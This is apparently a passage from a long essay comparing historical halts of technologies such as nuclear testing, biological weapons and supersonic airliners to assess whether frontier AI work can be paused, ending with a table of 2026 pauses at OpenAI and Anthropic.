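Floyd (2026) said that the monitoring network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives three possibilities: an explosion was too small for the network to detect, analysts missed it, or there was none. Inspectors might have settled the question, but the treaty that would allow inspections is not in force, partly because neither the accuser nor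 the accused has ratified it.

In March DiNanno told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He also said that Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that by August another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, was saying that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparations to resume explosive testing.

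The disadvantage may be small. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites Jill Hruby, who used to run the American programme, as saying that very small tests would yield some extra information but are not needed to maintain the arsenal. China has tested far less than the United States and might learn more from such tests, but it would not learn nearly as much as the Americans did from a thousand explosions, most of them much larger.

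The halt in nuclear testing was still in place in November 2026, though officials on both sides were openly discussing its end. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, urged the nuclear powers to keep their moratoria but thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. He repeated that Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested.

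### The biological weapons halt that survived cheating

*President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons programmes by the late 1960s. The Americans had a research laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". The following February he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but kept its defensive research.

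Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do so first. His advisers had been reviewing the policy since May, and the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, but there is little reason to doubt it on this point. The United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons, which were faster and much more predictable than a disease. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

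Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years. So the government gave up something that worked, like Pluto's engine, but did not think it was losing much.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

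The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, using civilian institutes as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Scientists who left for the West from 1989 onwards described how large the programme was. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered it to end.

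The United States did not restart its own programme in 1980, when it had good reason to be suspicious, or in 1992, after an admission. For most of that time its leaders knew little about the scale of the Soviet work, so the halt did not face its hardest test until the Cold War was ending. They could still have used the suspicions of 1980 to justify a new programme, but they preferred to rely on nuclear weapons and research into defence.

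Soviet leaders decided that biological weapons were necessary, even though the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and by the same reasoning should have found biological ones unnecessary. A government cannot tell what a rival will do from its own judgment that a weapon has little value to itself.

### When a halt needs inspectors

In his speech accusing China, DiNanno quoted a 1961 article by Fred Iklé, an American arms control expert. Iklé argued that what matters once someone detects a violation is "the political and military consequences". DiNanno used the quotation to defend leaving treaties that Russia had broken. Iklé's argument also helps show when a halt needs verification, because a government has little need to detect cheating that would not hurt it.

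By that standard, the United States could safely give up biological weapons without checking on anyone. It could not safely rely on the same trust for full-scale nuclear tests in 1958, because secret underground explosions might have given the Soviet Union better warheads. Today the network can detect tests of that size, and the remaining argument is about explosions too small to detect, including how valuable they are. Someone who agrees with Hruby can accept a few undetected tests, while someone who agrees with DiNanno needs inspectors or wants the United States to test too.

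The biological weapons halt looks much less successful if the aim was to stop the Soviet programme too. The weapons' low military value protected the American halt, but only inspections could have given other countries a reasonable chance of discovering that the convention was not working.

Verification cannot make a government stay in a halt that it wants to leave. Inspectors could not have prevented the Soviet tests of September 1961, which the Soviet Union announced on the radio. They might have noticed the preparations and given the Americans a few months' warning.

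Preparations to resume nuclear testing are a problem even when nobody intends to test. The United States aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. A basic test might come sooner, because much of that time would be spent meeting safety and environmental rules that a president could waive in an emergency. This readiness makes the halt easier to accept for American officials who fear a fault in the warheads, because they know the country can test again. But Russia and China also keep their sites ready, and each government has to guess what the others are doing at theirs. In 2023, satellite images showed new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at sites in all three countries.

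Experiments meant to help detect secret nuclear tests can arouse suspicion because, from a satellite, they could look much like preparations for a nuclear test. Russia has questioned American experiments in 2023 and 2024 that used ordinary explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Americans have since carried out another, which imitated a decoupled explosion.

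Rusten wants the nuclear powers to let one another measure neutrons at their sites, which would show whether an experiment had started a chain reaction. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits could take place without the treaty being in force.

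Rivals may still distrust a country that gives up its ability to restart. The United States destroyed its biological weapons and turned much of its main laboratory over to cancer research, but former Soviet weapons scientists have said they and their colleagues assumed the Americans were continuing the program in secret.

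## Lists of abandoned technologies and what they can prove

People who want to slow AI development often cite lists of technologies that the world has declined to pursue, such as biological weapons, human cloning, nuclear power and the firearms that Japan's shoguns banned. A list can cover many more cases than a detailed history, but most entries get only a line or two, which is seldom enough to tell whether anyone chose to hold back.

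### Who made the lists, and why

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the idea that technology follows an inevitable path and that trying to avoid any part of it would be futile and extreme. She lists ten kinds of work that she guesses are very valuable and that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. They include fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

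She also thinks that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Matthijs Maas, who thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, has collected about 160 candidate cases and scored each for how strong the restraint was and how well it applies to advanced AI. He calls the scores subjective and says many of the cases need much more investigation.

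Some examples in his Verfassungsblog essay are only delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Useful technologies can evidently be delayed for a long time, but nobody in these cases gave one up to protect other people.

The lists are not independent. Grace says in a note that she took some inspiration from Maas's spreadsheet and from GPT-3, an early language model. AI Impacts, which published her essay, keeps its own list with many of the same entries. If a case appears on all three lists, that doesn't mean three people found it separately.

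### Three entries examined more closely

AI Impacts has published case studies of three entries, with estimates of what people gave up.

One example is geoengineering, which here means releasing particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year. The project's summary list gives only the worldwide benefit, which is at least a hundred times what any one government is turning down.

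Before 2006, scientists treated geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still oppose geoengineering, so funders rarely pay for research on it, and environmental groups campaign against outdoor experiments. Researchers have planned two such experiments since 2010 and carried out neither. AI Impacts concludes that blocking research on a technology can prevent its use, because governments will not rely on a method that nobody has tested.

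The restraint has not held completely. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. Each balloon carried less than ten grams of sulphur, far too little to affect the climate, but the company didn't need a research grant or climate scientists' approval to launch them.

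The study of nuclear power, which has the same main title, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), finds that some countries accept costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, as well as thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to avoid it. Most of these deaths are from the air pollution of coal and gas plants. France, by contrast, gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors.

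The American estimate depends heavily on what nuclear power would replace. AI Impacts considers moving 20 per cent of American electricity from coal to nuclear, and assumes that nuclear would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour under different regulations. That would save $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives. If nuclear replaced gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and the number of lives saved about 2,000. Between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 per cent and gas's share rose to 40 per cent, so the smaller estimate is becoming the more relevant one.

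The German figures are better supported because Germany actually closed its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. The estimated gain from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion.

AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that covid vaccines could have arrived two months sooner if researchers had deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it. Researchers might have gained six months by skipping the preparations and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, but the study calls this very speculative. Two months would have saved between 20,000 and 110,000 American lives, depending on the method used. The study multiplies these figures by six for a rough world total of 120,000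 to 660,000.

Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* separately reports an estimated gain of one to eight months, which would have saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life, or 720,000 for each month. If each death meant the loss of about ten years of life, a two-month gain would have saved about 144,000 people, near the bottom of AI Impacts' range.

Challenge trials were never fully off limits, since ethics boards have approved dozens of them for other diseases. AI Impacts thinks the boards are cautious because people blame them for approving a harmful trial but rarely credit them for a successful one.

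*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on the three studies to conclude that social norms can be a strong barrier, especially when regulators enforce them. It also concludes that limiting the use of a technology slows its development, because builders learn to make things cheaply by making many of them. AI Impacts is less sure that a taboo could hold back AI research as one did geoengineering, since many people have already built careers in AI.

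AI Impacts has given conflicting accounts of whether the vaccine makers were tempted. Its vaccine study says being two months faster could probably have earned Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars in extra profit, but AI Impacts doubted this in a later summary. The summary is probably right, because the US government had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before any vaccine was approved, so being faster would mostly have brought the same sales forward.

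None of the three cases is a midstream halt. Work on geoengineering had hardly begun, and nuclear power and challenge trials were already in use. The studies are therefore better evidence about how societies keep a technology rare than about how they stop one that is still being developed.

### How much did protest contribute?

Protesters helped stop several of the technologies on these lists, and one researcher has tried to estimate how much difference they made. Each figure below is the chance of the outcome with protests minus the chance without them.

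| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter British climate policies in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5 to 15 |
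| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10 to 30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build them, late 1960s | 1 to 15 |

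These estimates are informed guesses. The researcher spent two to four hours on each case and disclosed having joined AI protests. An early version calculated the protests' effect as 100 per cent minus the chance of restraint without them, until a reader pointed out that restraint wasn't necessarily certain just because it happened.

Even if the estimates are right, protest was a contributing cause more often than a decisive one. The upper figure is 30 points or less in seven of the eleven rows. SPICE shows how hard it is to judge the cause. Opponents published an open letter against the experiment, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application. The researcher also chose cases where protesters got at least some of what they wanted, so the table can't show how often protest fails.

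### Eleven abandonments and three questions

Apart from the delays, the Verfassungsblog essay lists eleven technologies or groups of technologies that governments deliberately abandoned or never pursued. To see which of them resemble a halt on frontier AI for safety reasons, it helps to ask whether work was under way, whether risk to other people was a main reason for stopping, and whether a rival continued.

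A halt is stronger evidence of restraint if a competitor continued, because stopping is harder then. But the competitor's work also means that the technology survived, which is a bad outcome for anyone who wanted it eliminated.

| Abandoned technology | Work under way? | Risk to others a main reason? | Did a rival continue? | Source for the doubtful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exotic nuclear missiles and space-based missile defences | Some, including Pluto | Not for Pluto; unclear for the others | Not for Pluto at the time | Air & Space Forces Magazine on Pluto; AI Impacts lists the Excalibur project apart from cases of ethical restraint |
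| Weather control in the Vietnam War | Yes, already in use | Unclear | Unclear | Verfassungsblog credits treaties |
| Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb | No | Unclear | No | Verfassungsblog gives no reason |
| Most of 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes | In some cases | Varies | Yes | Verfassungsblog counts programmes that governments only considered |
| "Death dust" radiological weapons | Unclear | Unclear | No, three powers gave them up | Verfassungsblog gives no reason |
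| OGAS, an early Soviet computer network | Unclear | No | Yes, the United States | Verfassungsblog says a committee ended it |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes, the Soviet Union | Nixon Foundation, on the American decision |
| Project Westford, a belt of copper needles in orbit | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Verfassungsblog gives no reason |
| French hovertrains | Yes | No | Unclear | Verfassungsblog blames conflicts of interest |
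| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Yes | No | Yes, briefly | GAO and Garthoff |
| The Pentagon's ten-year project on thinking machines | Yes | No | Yes, AI research elsewhere | Verfassungsblog says the money went to applied computing |

None of the eleven cases clearly meets all three criteria. Biological weapons come closest, but the United States gave them up mainly because it thought them unnecessary. Concern for other people was at most one reason among several.

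The second question rules out the most cases. Studying the records could change several of the unclear answers to yes. The United States used weather control from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the monsoon and flood enemy roads, and stopped two days after a journalist exposed it. Officials may have stopped because they feared embarrassment more than harm. The treaty against such methods came five years later, so it can't have ended the operation, though it may have discouraged a new one.

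The entry on nuclear weapons programmes combines dozens of decisions, and some of those might pass all three tests. Sweden, for example, had the technical ability to build a bomb by the late 1950s and gave up its programme in 1968, while the Soviet Union kept its weapons. But Sweden did so largely for its own sake, because its leaders thought a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war, and the governing party wanted the money for other things.

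### Objections and replies

Many of the technologies on the lists may not have been worth having. Grace adds to her entry on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that maybe they "just aren't useful". Without the doubtful entries, the lists would still include some technologies that had customers, such as nuclear power.

Grace's more ambitious reply is that if advanced AI would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is worthless to them too, so useless machines are the right comparison. This argument works only if the people deciding believe the danger is that great. A developer who expects a large profit and a small risk is still tempted to build it, even if that expectation is wrong.

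Another objection is that a technology restrained in one country may still thrive elsewhere. Europe plants about 0.1 million hectares of genetically modified crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Protesters kept the crops out of most European fields but didn't stop companies from developing them.

Grace answers that countries with different cultures have often arrived at similar limits. As far as she knows, hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic alteration of people, even though there is no explicit agreement between them. Authorities in China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Human cloning and genetic alteration are among the best entries on any list of abandoned technologies because so many countries have held back, though it is hard to say how much any government thought it was giving up.

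Early electric cars show how easily a list-maker can get the cause wrong. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas says they had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A sceptical reader thought weak batteries were a much more likely reason, and pointed out that lithium-ion batteries have improved from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in the early 1990s to about 300.

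That graph begins about ninety years too late to settle the matter. Another reader replied that the two explanations overlap, because electric cars got their feminine image partly from their short journeys and from not needing a hand crank. The battery is still the simpler explanation, since a short range is a drawback for touring whatever buyers think about masculinity. Under either explanation, nobody decided to stop making electric cars for the sake of other people, so this isn't an example of restraint.

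The most serious problem is that the lists leave out failed attempts, so they can't show how often attempts to stop a technology succeed. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates turned out to be real successes, the success rate would be 80 per cent if people had tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 10 per cent if they had tried to stop 1,600.

Maas worries about the opposite bias, and he has a point, since a technology nobody built leaves few traces. But failed halts are easy to forget too. Work on the nuclear-powered aircraft continued for eight years after the first decision to end it in 1953, but someone listing abandoned technologies would record only the 1961 cancellation. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so we can't assume they cancel out.

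### What a list can settle

One solid case refutes the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology. Italy closed all its nuclear power stations by 1990 and has not reopened any, although a later Italian government put the cost at more than €50 billion. It is therefore a mistake to argue that AI cannot be stopped because no technology can be.

Careful writers make a weaker claim that is much harder to refute. Grace quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. The conjecture has no deadline, so a delay of two centuries would not refute it. The essay *are technologies inevitable* takes a middle position, arguing that accidents of history noticeably affect which technologies people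 develop, but that inventors may reach the same useful discoveries by many routes.

The same case can appear on opposite lists, depending on how long a halt must last to count as a success. Maas counts Japan's ban on firearms as restraint because it lasted 250 years. People who think technology always spreads count it as a failed attempt because Japan eventually had to adopt foreign technology. Someone who wants ten more years of AI safety research would consider a 250-year halt a complete success.

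A list of past halts cannot give the probability that a particular halt will hold. The essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses past bans to argue that a long halt on AI would not require a police state. One reader objected that historical analogies cannot account for unprecedented change, and expected cheap computer chips and drones to make surveillance far easier. If that is right, future governments could enforce a halt better than past ones did, and the historical record would understate the chance that a halt holds.

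To estimate how often halts hold, researchers would have to choose projects that someone tried to halt, whether or not the halt held. They could take every large American development programme that a president, a government council or either chamber of Congress had decided to end, and follow each one for twenty years. The nuclear-powered aircraft would then appear at least twice, because an attempt to end it failed in 1953 and another succeeded in 1961.

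## Which features the lasting halts share

Comparing a few well-documented halts can suggest why some lasted, which a long list of abandoned technologies cannot do. The table lists fifteen attempted halts, starting with those that have lasted for decades, followed by a partial success, shorter pauses, and failures. "Private revenue" means that someone was already earning money from customers for the work. Rivals include competing laboratories as well as countries.

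| Halt | Could one body stop the money? | Private revenue? | Substitute at hand? | Did the rival stop too? | Teams and equipment dispersed? | Exit condition? | Did it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, US, 1961 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, eventually | Partly | No | Yes |
| Project Pluto, US, 1964 | Yes | No | Yes | No known rival | Unclear | Loosely | Yes |
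| Biological weapons, US, 1969 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supersonic airliner, US, 1971 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, US, 1992 | Yes | No | Yes, from 1993 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Super Collider, US, 1993 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear rocket, US, 1973 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for seven months |
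| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for a year |
| Risky virus research, US, 2014 | Partly | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, for three years |
| Risky virus research, US, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, US, 1953 | No | No | Not yet | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Yes, in each country | No | No | Yes, at first | No | Loosely | No |
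| Concorde, Britain, 1964 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

### How to read the table

A feature that appears in every lasting halt may be necessary for a halt to last. A feature that appears in some lasting halts but never in a failed one may be sufficient.

In all six halts that have lasted for decades, one body could cut off the funding. Five of the six projects also had a substitute, and the sixth, the collider, had a partial one in Europe's smaller machine. These two features are the most likely to be necessary for a lasting halt. They are not sufficient, because Soviet leaders controlled the funding for biological weapons and had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but continued the programme. A halt can last while rivals continue, as it did for the airliner, the collider and the American biological weapons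 programme.

The dispersal of the team is the only feature that looks sufficient to make a halt last, but it is partly a result of the halt lasting. Engineers on the nuclear-powered aircraft, by contrast, stayed at work when the 1953 attempt to end the project failed. Governments can also pay for a new attempt long after the old team has gone, as they did with the nuclear rocket.

The shorter pauses all had an exit condition, and all of them held. Their holding is nearly true by definition, because such a pause only has to last until its condition is met.

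Every row of the table has "no" for private revenue, so the table can't show how revenue affects a halt. OpenAI's 2026 pauses are the only halts in this history that involved paying customers, and they ended within weeks.

### Why fifteen cases cannot settle it

The six lasting halts could share a feature by chance. If a third of all lasting halts had no central paymaster, all six halts in a random sample would still have one about 9 per cent of the time. The evidence that any feature is sufficient to make a halt last is weaker still, because there are only four failed halts to check it against. If a quarter of all failed halts had some feature, a random sample of four would include no halt with that feature 32 per cent of the time.

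The six lasting halts aren't a random sample. All are American and involved public money. Congress publishes its votes and auditors publish their reports, while a company that drops a project may tell nobody. A central paymaster and a lack of revenue may therefore be common in the table because they make a halt easier to discover.

The answers also depend on judgment about which cases count as halts. The Soviet Union arguably never stopped making biological weapons, so its row may not belong in the table. Without that row, the combination of a central paymaster and a substitute appears, at least partly, in every lasting halt and in no failed one, so it would look both necessary and sufficient for a halt to last.

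Features may also matter only in combination. The six yes-or-no features in the table can combine in 64 ways, and fifteen cases can cover at most 15 of them.

### Three close pairs

Comparing two similar cases gives better evidence, because fewer things differ between them. But no two of these cases differ in only one way.

In 1964, seven years before Congress ended the American airliner, Harold Wilson's new government decided to withdraw Britain from Concorde and sent its aviation minister to tell the French. France broke off diplomatic communication with London, and Britain gave in, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a British government history. In March 1969 the attorney general warned that leaving carried a "fifty-fifty chance" of "unacceptable costs" if France sued. Tony Benn, the technology minister, reminded the cabinet that 8,000 people were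 building the aircraft in Bristol, where he had his constituency. The cabinet postponed its decision.

Rising costs did not let Britain withdraw either. In 1973 a member of Parliament asked how far the cost would have to rise before the project counted as a redesign under the treaty. The minister replied that the treaty did not specify what would count as one, according to Hansard (1973), the official record of Parliament. The next year France wanted to raise production from 16 aircraft to 19. Britain reluctantly agreed to continue, and according to Sakade, the two countries changed the treaty to limit future production.

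The main difference between the two airliner projects was that Congress could end the American one on its own. Concorde had also already flown, while the American prototypes were unfinished, and according to American Heritage, the American project might have survived if it had been further along. The Americans had chosen a harder design, a titanium aircraft for 1,800 miles an hour instead of an aluminium one for about 1,400. Britain also wanted to join the Common Market, and France, its partner on Concorde, could veto its entry.

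The British government wanted to leave the Concorde project in 1964 and considered leaving again in 1969. Both times, fear of how France would respond helped keep it in. This is better evidence than the contrast with America that a foreign partner can make a project harder to halt.

Concorde also shows how a rival can delay a halt without preventing it. In *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, Horwitch (1982) found from the American programme's internal records that most senior officials doubted Concorde was a serious threat, and that fear of it never made them speed up the American aircraft. But supporters could always cite the foreign threat when their other arguments failed, and Horwitch thinks this kept the programme going for several years.

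In January 1966 the Pentagon economist Stephen Enke flew to Paris and London to explore "time phasing", which meant slowing the two programmes in proportion. He found the British gloomy about the money they expected to lose and the French committed to Concorde as a matter of national pride, and the programmes continued separately.

Neither the 1958 nor the 1992 nuclear test halt had a treaty in force, so a long halt does not require one. The main difference was that after the 1992 halt, American weapons designers soon had a substitute for testing. But by 1992 the Soviet Union had also collapsed, Russia was short of money, and the United States had a long record of tests to rely on. Any of these changes would have made stopping easier.

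The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes are the most similar pair of cases. Both governments had nuclear weapons, controlled the money, and signed the same convention, which had no inspections. The main difference was how useful their leaders thought the weapons were. The Soviet government could also hide a large programme in civilian institutes more easily than an American president could hide one from Congress.

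The "yes" for the rival in the table's Soviet row is misleading. The Americans had stopped, but Soviet weapons scientists assumed they had not, so the American halt could not reassure them.

### Were the technologies worth having?

A simpler explanation may be that the halts held because the technologies were not worth having. If so, most of the table is irrelevant. A fair test has to judge each technology's worth using evidence from before its halt. Otherwise, any lasting halt could be taken as proof that the technology was not worth having.

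The U.S. supersonic airliner fits this pattern well because private industry never agreed to finance it alone, according to Bugos (1976) in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*. In 1963 the government asked manufacturers to pay a quarter of the cost. Within two weeks, four of them, including General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, said they did not expect to take part on those terms. Nobody expected a profit for 15 years. The airlines had just bought their first jets and would probably have preferred to wait at least 10 to 15 years before committing to supersonic ones.

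Manufacturers argued that the government had to pay because the programme would cost more than the combined net worth of the divisions that would build the aircraft. Opponents replied that this only showed how risky the project was. Concorde's sales later supported the opponents' view. British Airways and Air France took seven production aircraft each, and six others never carried passengers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

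The nuclear-powered aircraft, Project Pluto and the American biological weapons programme also fit this pattern, because the officials who ended them thought other weapons could serve the same purpose. The nuclear rocket fits it too, because it had no mission.

Four technologies resist the explanation:

- Recombinant DNA was plainly valuable, and the biologists who paused their work wanted to go on with it.
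- Some virus researchers planned to resume their experiments as soon as the 2014 pause ended.
- European governments thought a collider worth building even after Congress had abandoned the American one.
- Some American officials want to be able to test nuclear weapons again.

The first two halts were short, and the collider was worth much more to physicists than to the members of Congress who voted on it. Nuclear testing is the best example of something governments still value but have halted for a long time, though they lose less by not testing because the laboratories have a substitute for tests.

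The explanation also fails because projects can continue after the people paying for them have lost faith in them. The nuclear-powered aircraft project continued despite a 1953 decision to end it, and Wilson's government paid for Concorde despite doubting its commercial prospects. Low value gave officials a reason to stop a project, but they also needed the power to cut off its funding. Together, these two factors explain the lasting halts much better than either does alone.

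### How Maas, AI Impacts and RAND explain restraint

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names three conditions that seem to have helped a country or institution hold back on its own: a distant and uncertain payoff with no profitable stages before it, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks all three are absent or weaker for AI.

The airliner, the collider and the nuclear aircraft and rocket all needed long development before they could be used. Bugos compares the supersonic airliner with the DC-2, a new airliner that took $300,000 and 21 months to develop in 1932. In 1963, a conservative estimate for designing the supersonic airliner and building prototypes was $1 billion. Nuclear tests and biological weapons fit this pattern less well, because both countries already had usable weapons when they agreed to stop.

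Having a single institution in charge is similar to having a central paymaster, as listed in the table, but such an institution can also keep a project going, as the Soviet government did with biological weapons. Public aversion is less common among the lasting halts. It helped end the American airliner but was not the main reason for ending the collider, the nuclear aircraft or Pluto.

AI Impacts puts more weight on social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. Norms explain the biologists' pauses better than the lasting halts. Researchers observed the moratoria of 1974 and 2012 for about a year at most, and the threat of losing grants may have contributed to their compliance. The airliner project, one of the lasting halts, ended even though nearly half of Congress still wanted it.

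AI Impacts also points out that norms are usually local (French and Italian attitudes to nuclear power differ, for example), though scientists can spread them across borders. It warns that even strong norms may not be enough for AI. Two nuclear power stations carry roughly twice the risk of one, so keeping them rare reduces the danger, but keeping dangerous AI systems rare would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world.

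*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already want to copy the rules governing them for AI, so his sample has a selection problem too. He concludes that rules work better when the people involved agree on norms, when there are physical things to control, and when government and industry cooperate.

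Encryption provides some of the missing evidence on private revenue. For about two decades, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones. During that time, banks, online shops and health care providers came to depend on encryption, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway. After a critical report from the National Academies in 1996, new legislation and court cases, the government dropped most of the controls within a few years. The controls were not a halt, and revenue was not the only reason they failed, since software is harder to contain than uranium. But they show how hard it is to keep a restriction that a growing industry opposes.

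Vermeer also compares two debates over genetic engineering. In 1974 a small group of biologists agreed on a narrow safety question about recombinant DNA. The later debate over editing human embryos, which makes changes that descendants can inherit, involved more people, more money and ethical disagreements that experiments could not settle. A Chinese scientist went ahead despite the debate and announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Some scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium, but other leading scientists thought it unnecessary and unhelpful.

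Vermeer infers from this history that a moratorium on AI development is unlikely to succeed unless people agree about the risks, though he thinks a serious incident could change that. He notes that many who wrote or signed a 2023 call for an AI pause ignored it. His conclusion is convincing for voluntary moratoria, which depend on people choosing to comply, but it applies less to a halt imposed by whoever controls the funding. The airliner's supporters, for example, never accepted the case against it, but they could not build it without the money.

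## Who can stop frontier AI work, and what the pauses of 2026 stopped

The best-known call for an AI pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company a few months later.

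No leading AI laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter, and no government ordered one to. Several of the biologists who signed the July 1974 letter ran the laboratories doing the research it covered, and most of their field depended on one funder. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2023 letter, and their companies' money came from investors and customers the signatories had no power over.

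In 2026 the people who did control two of those companies began to stop some of their own work.

### Six pauses at two companies

The table lists the main pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. In each case the company ordered the pause itself and kept the right to decide when to end it.

| Company and date | What stopped | What went on | Condition for resuming | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
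| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | New safety and security requirements | Probably under six weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Products already on sale | Repairs to its research systems | 11 days |
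| OpenAI, from September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | Meeting its release criteria | Overtaken by GPT-6.2 on 17 November |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training, products | Tighter rules for tests | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, products | Enough progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks |

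### OpenAI's summer

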